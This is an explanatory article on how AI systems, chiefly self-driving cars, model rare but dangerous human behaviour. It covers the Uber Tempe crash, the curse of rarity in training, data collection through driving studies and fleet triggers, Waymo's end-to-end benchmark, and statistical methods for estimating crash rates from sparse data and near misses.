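# Modelling rare but consequential human behaviour in AI systems that interact with people

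## What rare and consequential human behaviour is

Self-driving cars, aircraft warning systems, factory robots and chatbots all act on predictions of what the people around them will do. Most people behave in ordinary ways most of the time, so predictions based on ordinary behaviour usually work well. But a small share of what people do is unusual and can lead to death or serious injury. Researchers who model such behaviour try to make systems account for it without treating every pedestrian as about to jump into the road.

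A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a system does not account for such behaviour. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a place with no crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records.

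The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software failed at the next step, classifying her and predicting her path. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path partly from the goal typical of that class. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing path from the person's movement, though only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

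The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, then "other", and switched between the two several times before labelling her a bicycle, "other" again, and finally a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving steadily across the road. Just after a change, it usually predicted that she would stand still. When a label lasted, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply. The software also held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

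The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down until about a second before the crash. The NTSB also faulted Uber's safety management. Uber could still fix the prediction error, and it later allowed the software to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block and to keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 predicted the pedestrian's path 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time.

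Uber knew before the crash that people crossed the road there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and it trained them for that. In the year of the crash, Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer who has long worked on the safety of self-driving cars, wrote on a slide in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that a pedestrian in the road "is expected".

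### Probability, severity and the long tail

Tail behaviour is a human action that is rare in a given setting and can cause serious harm there. Its probability and severity both depend on the setting. The city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians in a day on a stretch of North Mill Avenue, and a nearby concert had probably raised the number. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north along the same road. On a crowded shopping street, mid-block crossings would be routine, and a system that encountered fifty a day would have plenty of chances to learn about them. Severity is the harm an action can cause, and the usual outcome is a poor guide to it. Most people who cross mid-block reach the other side, and the ten-year crash history of the Tempe site listed no injured pedestrian.

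The expected harm of an outcome is its probability multiplied by its severity. Rare outcomes can dominate the total, as they do in US crash figures. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many crash outcomes of each severity occurred in 2019 and puts a money value on each, including lost quality of life. The table groups some of its categories.

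| Outcome | Number in 2019 | Average cost of each | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle damaged, nobody hurt | 19.3 million vehicles | $5,300 | 7.4% |
| Person unhurt in a crash that injured others | 4.5 million | $3,300 | 1.1% |
| Minor or moderate injury | 4.3 million | $101,000 | 32.0% |
| Serious to critical injury | 168,000 | $2.4 million | 29.4% |
| Death | 36,500 | $11.3 million | 30.1% |

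The last two rows account for less than 1 percent of the outcomes but about 60 percent of the harm. The 60 percent figure depends on how one values a life. If one counts only economic costs, such as repairs, medical care and lost work, the two rows account for about 35 percent, and vehicle damage in crashes that hurt nobody accounts for 30 percent. More recent valuations still place a death far above less severe outcomes. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* gives $14.4 million for a death in 2024 and $19,000 for a person with no visible injury.

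The few outcomes in the table cover every harm, but the behaviours that lead to them are too varied for a short list. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of event that are rare individually but not collectively. In Tech Brew (2026), Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gives the example of someone carrying a disco ball down the street. Few drivers will ever see that, but every driver eventually sees someone just as odd. An event can also be unusual only because of how it combines familiar things. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Any decent driving dataset contains people, poles and stop signs. Yet in the first case the car should stop and then go on once the way is clear, while in the second it should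 stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round.

Developers can work through such events one at a time only if there are few enough kinds, and Koopman's 2018 slides give a worked example. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every problem they see. If there are only 100 equally common kinds of surprise, each turns up about ten times during the test, and with luck the developers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the car still meets a surprise every million miles, so the early test reports look the same. But the test reveals only about 1 percent of the kinds, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from one million miles to only 1.01 million. Koopman put a question mark beside the claim that real roads resemble the second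 case. By 2026 Koopman was arguing that companies had spent tens of billions of dollars finding out that there are too many kinds to catch them all.

### Why people do it

Tail behaviour has several sorts of cause, and the cause affects what a system can hope to predict. Slips and inattention are the most familiar. Blincoe and colleagues attribute 10,546 US deaths in 2019 to crashes in which at least one driver was distracted. Incapacity covers illness, drink, drugs and mental-health crises: alcohol caused crashes that killed 11,921 people that year, a third of all road deaths. A chatbot user who plans suicide during a crisis belongs under the same heading. Deliberate rule-breaking includes speeding, which played a part in crashes that killed 10,192. (One crash can involve a driver who is drunk, speeding and distracted, so these figures overlap.)

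Hostility is rarer in the records. Among 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode before the Tempe crash, the NTSB lists two in which a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. Finally, people react to the machine itself. The NTSB described the Tempe operator's long spells of looking away as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that nearly always works. The machine's good record had helped cause her lapse, and she might have paid attention in an ordinary car.

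These causes call for different expectations. A distracted driver does not time a lapse around what the other car is doing, so past frequencies are a fair guide. A hostile person may look for whatever the system handles badly, which makes past frequencies a poor guide. A drunk driver will probably still be drunk a mile later, so one swerve is a reason to expect another. Someone who breaks a rule on purpose often has an understandable goal, such as a shorter walk, which a system can take into account.

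In practice the causes mix, and investigators often cannot separate them afterwards. The woman in Tempe was crossing illegally, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her. A car has a few seconds and far less information than investigators do, so it can rarely do better than assign probabilities to several explanations.

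### How systems learn, and the curse of rarity

Uber's engineers designed a system that didn't account for people crossing mid-block. A system that learns its predictions from recorded driving can have the same omission even if nobody chose it.

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training sets roughly as follows. Developers feed the network a recorded scene, such as a person standing at the kerb, and it calculates what the person is likely to do next. The training software compares this forecast with what the person did and computes, for each parameter, which way a small change would reduce the error. Together, these directions form the gradient. The software averages the gradients from a batch of scenes, adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch, repeating this many thousands of times.

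Suppose the person steps out in front of the car in one scene out of a million. If each training batch has 1,000 scenes, about 999 batches in every 1,000 contain no such scene, and in the remaining one it counts for a thousandth of the average. A network that always predicted the person would stay put would be right 999,999 times in a million. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) says that training of this kind tends to produce models that reproduce normal driving. It also cites researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, who searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs and picked out 11 rare scenarios, such as an out-of-control motorcycle. These scenarios made up 0.03 percent of the data.

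Public data will not fill the gap, because the widely used driving datasets contain almost no safety-critical events, as *RCG* (2025) notes. A developer may not notice the omission, because standard benchmarks under-sample the same dangerous situations, according to the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026). A model can therefore score well on these benchmarks and still fail when a person does something unusual.

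Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, named this problem and gave it a mathematical form. The curse of rarity arises when the events that matter are so improbable, among so many varying circumstances, that most of the available data carries very little information about them. Liu and Feng divide the training data into normal events and a small set of critical events, B, and assume that the normal events contribute nothing on average to the gradient that matters for safety. They then compare two ways of estimating that gradient: averaging over all the examples, or setting the contribution of every normal example to zero. Both give the right answer on average. They differ in variance, that is, in how widely the estimate scatters from one batch to the next:

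variance using all examples ≥ 10^r × variance using only critical ones, where r = −log₁₀(probability of B)

For events that make up a millionth of the data, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times greater. The normal examples push the parameters in directions that cancel out only in the long run, and within any one batch what remains of those pushes far outweighs the rare event's small contribution. Liu and Feng call the growth exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten; an event ten times rarer has ten times the variance. The result also holds only if gradients are typically the same size for critical and normal examples. Liu and Feng expect this to be approximately true at the start of training, when the parameters are still random, so the million-fold figure describes an idealised case and nobody measured it on a working car.

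*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a reason why the noise does not fade once a network has mastered ordinary driving. A driver at a junction can often do several safe things, but the recording shows only the one the driver chose. Even if a network predicts the probabilities of those choices exactly, its prediction will therefore differ from the recorded choice in nearly every scene, and each mismatch shifts its parameters at random. In the paper's simplified model, nine in ten examples are of this common, ambiguous kind, and the number of examples needed to learn a rare case grows with the square of its rarity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua both work at Mobileye, which sells driving technology and promotes its own way around the problem, but the derivation is public and simple enough to check.

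Collecting more driving data does not solve this problem, because it adds ordinary events, and their noise, in the same proportion as rare ones. Standard methods for imbalanced data, such as giving the rare class extra weight, can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one, but Liu and Feng say the ratios in safety-critical driving tasks are often more than a million to one. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because they have fewer dangerous encounters to learn from.

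Useful examples are also hard to pick out. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), which makes an earlier version of the argument, points out that a system needs examples of near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show how a crash was avoided. Much of the recording of any crash is also uneventful driving that gives no information about the crash.

The curse of rarity has limits. People learn to drive in under a hundred hours, mostly without a crash, because they already have a general understanding of other people. Liu and Feng therefore see promise in large language and vision models, which learn from far more than driving logs. Common behaviour may also provide some information about rare behaviour. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a single formula fits both everyday driving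 and its dangerous extremes, and that crash rates simulated with it agree with real ones. Such a formula can help estimate how often drivers go to extremes, but it is less likely to help with the disco ball. The curse also hardly explains the Tempe crash, since Uber's cars had often driven the route, and the designers only had to put a known behaviour into the software. But the general problem persists, and *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) still uses the curse of rarity to illustrate a major obstacle to fully autonomous driving.

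Engineers respond in several steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. They record rare behaviour, including near misses that nobody reports to the police, and use the records to estimate how often it happens for a given amount of activity. They then build models that predict what a person will do next and assign some probability to unusual actions. Because those predictions will sometimes be wrong, the system must also detect when a person departs from them and act, often before the evidence is conclusive. Finally, developers have to test whether the system does this in time, without waiting for a real event that could hurt someone.

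## Collecting records of rare behaviour

Police crash reports are the oldest source. Officers usually arrive after the event and reconstruct it from the site, the damage and what the people involved tell them. Their reports include the worst outcomes, but dangerous behaviour can take years to show up in them. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that drivers can misjudge gaps or turn aggressively on red at a junction for years before they cause enough crashes to affect the statistics. The crash history in Tempe also gave no warning. Police records also leave out near misses and the many minor crashes that people don't report.

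Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has also required named companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was hit. For systems designed to drive without a driver, it also covers crashes in which a vehicle is towed or property damage exceeds a threshold.

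NHTSA warns against treating these reports as a representative sample. Companies do not have to state how many miles their vehicles drove. A company whose cars transmit data automatically may learn of a crash almost at once, while another hears of it only if the owner gets in touch. The company that monitors its cars more closely can therefore look more dangerous. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative of a crash confidential, which is where a reader would learn what the people involved did. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) again questioned how much the public can learn from such filings.

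### Recording ordinary drivers

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers can record the seconds before a crash by putting cameras and sensors in volunteers' own cars and letting them drive as usual. The largest such study with video was part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which followed about 3,400 drivers at six US sites between 2010 and 2013. Four cameras in each car filmed the driver's face, the driver's hands, the road ahead and the road behind, while other instruments logged speed, braking, acceleration and radar readings.

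Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, report 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes in 5.5 million trips. They counted a near-crash when someone had to make a rapid, unplanned manoeuvre (braking, steering or accelerating) to avoid a crash. Most of the crashes were minor, including 637 low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn. Only 271, about one per 20,000 trips, were serious enough that the driver would probably have had to report them to the police.

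The team also coded 32,586 short samples of ordinary driving, because a list of crashes cannot show which behaviour is dangerous. Drivers check their mirrors often, so many who crash will have done so just beforehand. Without ordinary driving for comparison, checking mirrors would look like a cause of crashes.

SHRP 2 filmed behaviour that police can only infer when they write crash reports, but it filmed from only one of the cars involved. The cameras rarely showed whether the other driver was drunk or looking at a phone. Staff also checked nearly every trip by hand to see who was driving, and dropped more than a tenth of them because the driver had probably not agreed to take part. Only nine of the 3,358 cars had no such trips. The study therefore cannot show how people who borrow a car drive it, which may well differ from how its owner does.

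Reviewers also have to turn recordings into data, and they sometimes disagree. More than 100 trained reviewers worked on SHRP 2, filling in 75 entries for each crash or near-crash. In regular tests, their answers for such events matched those of senior staff 88 percent of the time on average. For the main driver-behaviour entry, which covers things like speeding and aggressive driving, they matched only 70 to 80 percent of the time. When reviewers were retested on the same event, typically two months later, they gave the same answer 91 percent of the time. A model trained on such labels learns the reviewers' inconsistencies along with the behaviour.

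### Roadside, drone and simulator recordings

Roadside sensors record everyone who passes, including people who would never volunteer for a study. Software extracts each road user's path from the recordings and can then compute measures such as time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Errors in the paths carry over into these measures, so if the software loses track of a pedestrian behind a van or swaps the identities of two people, it can overlook a near miss or report one that never happened.

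Salah and colleagues compare three kinds of sensor. Fixed cameras are cheap, but they measure distance poorly and work badly in the dark. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works at night and covers a radius of up to about 100 metres, but heavy rain, fog and snow degrade it. Drones can film a whole junction from above, but only while the battery lasts, and wind can distort the recorded paths. Lidar is easier for a city to approve than cameras because it records only anonymous clouds of points, not faces and number plates. However, these points do not show whether a pedestrian has looked at the approaching car. Waymo protects the people in its driving recordings by modifying them before release.

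Even large recordings can contain few of the encounters that matter. *highD*, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, covers 110,507 vehicles. *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2020) found 67,455 cases in it in which another vehicle posed some challenge to the one under study. Encounters with pedestrians are much rarer. At one urban junction, *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems* (2022) extracted 369 encounters between vehicles but only 33 between a vehicle and a pedestrian, nearly all of them presumably uneventful.

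Researchers can stage a rare event in a simulator as often as they like. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses 300 clips of 14 scripted scenarios and classes 192 of the clips as high-risk, including some of pedestrians crossing and cars cutting in. The experimenters chose those proportions, so the data can show how people react to a hazard but not how often one arises. Participants also know that nobody can get hurt. Experiments on a test track come closer to real driving, but the pedestrian is an actor or a dummy that moves on cue, so only the driver's behaviour is natural.

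### How a fleet trigger works

Companies that sell driving technology can collect far more records than any study. Mobileye receives daily uploads from over 8 million vehicles. That is too much for people to watch, so software picks out clips using triggers, which are rules that select a clip when a signal crosses a threshold. Most of the signals are simple. SHRP 2 ran a dozen triggers over its recorded trips and published the thresholds and results. The threshold for hard braking was 0.65 g, which slows a car by about 14 mph every second.

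| What set off the trigger | Flagged clips that showed a real conflict |
|---|---|
| Braking at 0.65 g or more | 22% |
| Driver pressed a button to mark an incident | 15% |
| Braking at 0.3 g or more on a freeway | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes came on | 4% |
| Sideways force of 0.75 g or more for 0.2 seconds | 2% |
| Swerve to one side and back within 2 seconds | under 1% |

The right-hand column is each trigger's precision, the share of flagged cases that are crashes, near-crashes or milder conflicts. The team set the thresholds low to miss fewer crashes, accepting many false alarms. Reviewers then watched the flagged clips, starting with the most violent movements.

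Recall, the share of real cases that the triggers flag, is much harder to measure, because someone would have to watch everything the triggers did not flag. Hankey and colleagues expected that many near-crashes remained undetected, and later work confirmed this. *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* reports more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes in the same study, so the first search had found about four-fifths of the crashes now known but only about two-fifths of the near-crashes.

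Some events leave no trace in the signals. If another car almost hits the side of a participant's car, and the participant neither brakes nor swerves, the button may be the only way to catch it. The same is true when a child runs to the edge of the road and stops. Triggers detect only the kinds of events their designers anticipated, and anything built on the clips has the same gaps. Random samples partly remedy this, and SHRP 2's reviewers did find some missed events while checking trips for other reasons.

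Once a clip shows a problem, developers look for others like it. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a system called Meteor that does this automatically. Given a failure, such as an undetected object on the road, Meteor generates a hypothesis about the cause, for instance that the driving model gives too little weight to small, low objects that blend into the road surface. It then searches millions of hours of video for similar scenes. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, has already converted each clip into a list of numbers, which lets Meteor find clips that match a written description. If the driving model also fails on those clips, the failures support the hypothesis, and Meteor selects the most useful examples for training.

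Meteor does all of this without human labellers, though other companies use them, as Waymo did for the dataset described below. Developers add the selected clips to the training set, retrain the model, and search for failures again. Mobileye also generates artificial variations of the clips. This account comes from Mobileye itself, which gives no figures for how much the driving improves. The company also says that Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, combinations of conditions too unusual to repeat. That is a sensible use of effort, but it leaves out the rarest events.

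A fleet's driving style also affects which events it records. A car that slows down whenever it passes children seldom has to brake hard, so a hard-braking trigger seldom fires near them. The company has fewer crashes but also fewer recordings of children running out at close range, so its records understate how often children run out. This bias shifts with each software update, because changes in how the car drives affect which dangerous situations it gets into.

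### Waymo's long-tail dataset

Companies keep most of these clips to themselves. One exception is the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (WOD-E2E), which Xu, Lin and colleagues described in *WOD-E2E* (October 2025). "End-to-end" means that a single model turns camera images directly into a driving plan. The dataset has 4,021 segments of driving, each with video from eight cameras. Of these segments, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Xu and colleagues put the total at about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments at the stated length of 20 seconds would come to about 22 hours.

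To find the segments, Waymo first used software to label the objects, road layout and movements in its driving logs. It then applied rules to those labels to pick out events such as a vehicle in the next lane cutting aggressively across the car's path. For one category, Spotlight, it used Google's Gemini model to search the logs for particular unusual objects. The automatic search kept 0.1 percent of the miles, and human reviewers accepted about 30 percent of what it found, which gives the figure of 0.03 percent for rare scenarios in Waymo's logs. That figure depends on Waymo's criteria as well as on how often unusual events happen on the road.

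The dataset's 11 categories do not separate unusual human behaviour from everything else, so it cannot be counted exactly. The cut-in and cyclist categories mostly concern what other people do. The pedestrian category includes people who behave unexpectedly and people who act unsafely specifically because the vehicle is automated, but also ordinary crossings that are hard to see. The intersection category mixes drivers who break traffic rules with cable cars and poor visibility. The construction zone and debris categories mostly concern roadworks and objects, although one of the construction rules covers people in uniform directing traffic. The three largest categories are intersections, debris and pedestrians, so a good part of the dataset has little to do with unusual human behaviour.

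There is often more than one good response to a driving situation, so it would be unfair to compare a system's plan with what the recorded car did. Waymo therefore uses a Rater Feedback Score. A labeller finds the moment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to about a dozen. Raters choose three, including at least one they consider acceptable, and score them from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and can deduct more when faults combine.

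The system's plan earns points for closeness to one of these paths, checked three and five seconds ahead:

points = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, using the lengthwise or sideways error, whichever gives the larger ratio. The permitted distances are 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. At low speeds these limits shrink to as little as half. A plan inside the limits gets the path's full rating. One that is 1.2 metres to the side of a path rated 10, where the limit is 1 metre, gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The system keeps its best result among the three paths, averaged over the two times, and no segment can score below 4. Waymo then averages the scores across the 11 categories.

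The plan is never driven, and nobody in the recording reacts to it. The supplement to the paper's conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), tests whether the score is still meaningful by running the rated paths in a simulator where other road users could respond. The path with the best score was also the best by the simulator's measures, such as collisions and leaving the road, in 82 percent of cases. The usual measure, average distance from the recorded path, agreed with the simulator in 51 percent.

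The 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues discuss scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open, according to Waymo's *Challenges* page, and scores have risen slightly. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May. In October, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reported 8.135, the highest published score. Seo and Joa started with an existing model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They trained a small controller to adjust how strongly that reasoning, which is often wrong, influences the plan. In November, *NativeDrive* (2026) scored 7.86, the best of the methods it lists that do not use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

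Some of the gain may come from learning what the raters like. The top entry that Xu and colleagues discuss used the score itself as its training reward, and Seo and Joa trained their controller on some of the rated segments. Scores also remain lower on harder cases. The smaller version of *DriveMA*, for example, scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on Spotlight. The floor of 4 matters most for rare and dangerous behaviour, because a plan that runs into a pedestrian has the same minimum score as one that takes a wrong turn. A system that scored 9 on four-fifths of the segments in every category and 4 on the rest would average 8.0, close to the current record.

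## Estimating how often it happens

The simplest estimate of how often something happens is a rate, the number of events divided by the exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could have happened, usually miles driven in the case of road deaths. According to RAND, a US research institute, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013 while Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

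Miles driven are the wrong measure of exposure for some behaviour. Cars that stay on motorways can cover a million miles without passing a child, so the rate at which children run out per mile there doesn't predict the rate on a street beside a school. The number of children standing at the kerb as a car passes would be a better measure for that street. For a chatbot, the measure might be the number of users per week.

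### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles and nobody has died. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate probably isn't. If deaths occur independently at a true rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). This falls to 5 percent when λn is almost exactly 3, which gives the rule of three:

95% upper bound on the rate = 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, the fleet would have had a more than 95 percent chance of at least one death. The rule works for any measure of exposure. If a car has passed 1,000 children at the kerb and none has run out, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

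By the same rule, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. RAND published the 275-million-mile figure in 2016 and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance (quoted in Smith, 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*).

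In April 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million automated miles, according to a RAND statement quoted in Fortune (2016). Even if no one had died over that distance, a developer could only have concluded that the death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, which is about 210 times the human rate. Waymo's robotaxis have since driven far enough for useful comparisons with human drivers on the more common kinds of crash.

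The number of test miles required depends on the death rate for human driving. At the 2013 rate, it is 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million if one death occurs during the test. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) gives a US rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles for 2023, which lowers the death-free requirement to about 238 million miles. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. RAND counted 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

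The commentary site Driverless Future correctly objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. One crash can kill several people, and those deaths are not independent. However, the site's figures give about 1.09 deaths per fatal crash, so the correction raises the required distance by only 9 percent. A more serious problem is that the rule assumes a constant rate. Developers keep changing the software, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one.

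Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement. Over that distance, one would expect about 55 deaths at the human rate and 44 at a rate 20 percent lower. Chance typically moves a count of 44 up or down by about 7, so the two rates are hard to tell apart over shorter distances.

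*Automated Driving System Safety* criticises this estimate, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for relying on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The bell curve is accurate enough for 44 deaths, but for three it gives a 95 percent range of −0.4 to 6.4, and the number of deaths cannot be negative. The Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of independent events, gives 0.6 to 8.8.

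### Crashes that nobody reports

A rate is also too low if some of the events go unrecorded. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that about 32 percent of US injury crashes are not reported to the police. The evidence on unreported crashes includes consumer surveys and in-car observation, according to a summary from the Colorado Department of Transportation. If the police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, multiplying their count by about 1.47 gives the true number.

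The correction can reverse a comparison. It raises RAND's 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles to about 113, assuming that the share was the same in 2013 and holds for injuries as well as crashes. A robotaxi company that recorded every injury and had 100 per 100 million miles would look 30 percent worse than human drivers on the reported figures but 12 percent better on the corrected ones. This problem affects counts of deaths much less, which is one reason to use them even though deaths are rare.

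### Extrapolating from near misses

Crashes at a single junction are too rare to estimate their rate well by counting them. A junction with three crashes in three years has an observed rate of one a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.2 to 2.9 a year. Near misses are far more common, so researchers try to estimate the number of crashes from them.

They first need a measure of how near a near miss was. The most common is time to collision:

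time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The smallest value during an encounter measures how close the cars came to a crash, and zero means they touched. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for a serious conflict.

This formula suits one car following another. At junctions, where paths cross or curve, researchers use a two-dimensional version that predicts when the outlines of the two road users would overlap. Salah and colleagues cite a finding that the simple version can be off by roughly 20 percent for values below 1.5 seconds, so the choice matters even for close encounters. Some studies instead use post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. This measure requires no prediction, but it is available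 too late to warn anyone.

Time to collision misses some risks. A child standing still at the kerb is not on a collision course, so the value is infinite until the child steps out. The measure also does not capture severity, so a value of zero can mean a scraped bumper or a death.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how often events occur beyond the range of most observations. The peaks-over-threshold method applies it to near misses as follows. Researchers record the smallest time to collision in each encounter and keep only the encounters below a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds. For each of these they calculate the excess, y, which is the threshold minus the time to collision. An encounter that came within 1.1 seconds of a collision has an excess of 0.4. They then fit a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses:

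probability that the excess is greater than y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, sets how quickly the probability falls at first, and the shape, ξ, sets what happens further out. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is positive, the tail shrinks slowly and never ends, and when it is negative, the tail stops at an excess of σ/|ξ|. Researchers use this curve because mathematicians proved in the 1970s that, for a wide range of distributions, the part beyond a high enough threshold has approximately this form.

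A crash is an excess equal to the whole threshold, here 1.5 seconds. With a scale of 0.3, the answer depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape | Calculation | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Crashes among 10,000 near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5^(−10) | 1.7% | 173 |
| 0 | e^(−5) | 0.67% | 67 |
| −0.1 | 0.5^10 | 0.1% | 10 |
| −0.2 | 0^5 | 0 | 0 |

With a shape parameter of −0.2, the tail ends exactly where a crash would begin. But the four curves are similar over the range where most near misses lie, so a small sample can easily leave a researcher unsure which one to use.

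The threshold is another source of error. Ordinary encounters distort the curve if it is too lax, and too few near misses are left to fit a curve if it is too strict. Researchers usually choose it by looking at graphs, or take a fixed share of the most extreme encounters, such as 5 or 12 percent. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the threshold along with the other parameters, by fitting one curve to the ordinary encounters and a generalised Pareto to the extreme ones. At one Canadian junction, the graphs suggested a threshold of 0.9 seconds, whereas the best-fitting model put it at about 1.5.

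### How well the estimates match real crashes

Yue and colleagues measured post-encroachment time between cars in the same lane, using 11 hours of video from three junctions. Insurance records showed an average of 4.7, 0.3 and 3.3 rear-end crashes a year on the stretches of road they studied. They report that their method came closer to these numbers than the two older ways of setting a threshold. But the counts are small, and the paper reports them inconsistently, since the text gives a total of 43 crashes while the yearly figures add up to 25.

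Their results also show how fragile the extrapolation is. At the first junction, before any adjustment for traffic, the threshold is 1.52 seconds, and the average scale and shape they fitted make the tail end 1.51 seconds beyond it, almost exactly at the point of contact. A slight change in either parameter therefore determines whether the model predicts any crashes.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested whether simulated near misses could replace recorded ones, which would let planners assess a junction before it is built. They ran five one-hour simulations of each of five junctions in Leeds, using a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They compared the estimated crashes with three years of police records.

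Fitting a curve to each simulated hour and averaging the results gave estimates within the 95 percent range of the real crash rate at all five junctions. Pooling the five hours and fitting one curve did so at only three. At one junction with two recorded crashes in three years, the pooled method estimated zero, because the curve had a scale of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33, so its tail ended 1.27 seconds beyond a threshold of 1.5.

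Five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ranges are so wide that a guess of 1.2 crashes a year at every junction would also have been right five times. The scaling from simulated hours to a year is also questionable. Liu and colleagues simulated the weekday morning peak and applied the result to every hour of the year, which should make the estimates too high. Their printed formula multiplies the crash probability by the number of observation periods in a year but not by the number of near misses in each period, which should make the estimates too low. Police records also omit some crashes. These errors may have partly cancelled out.

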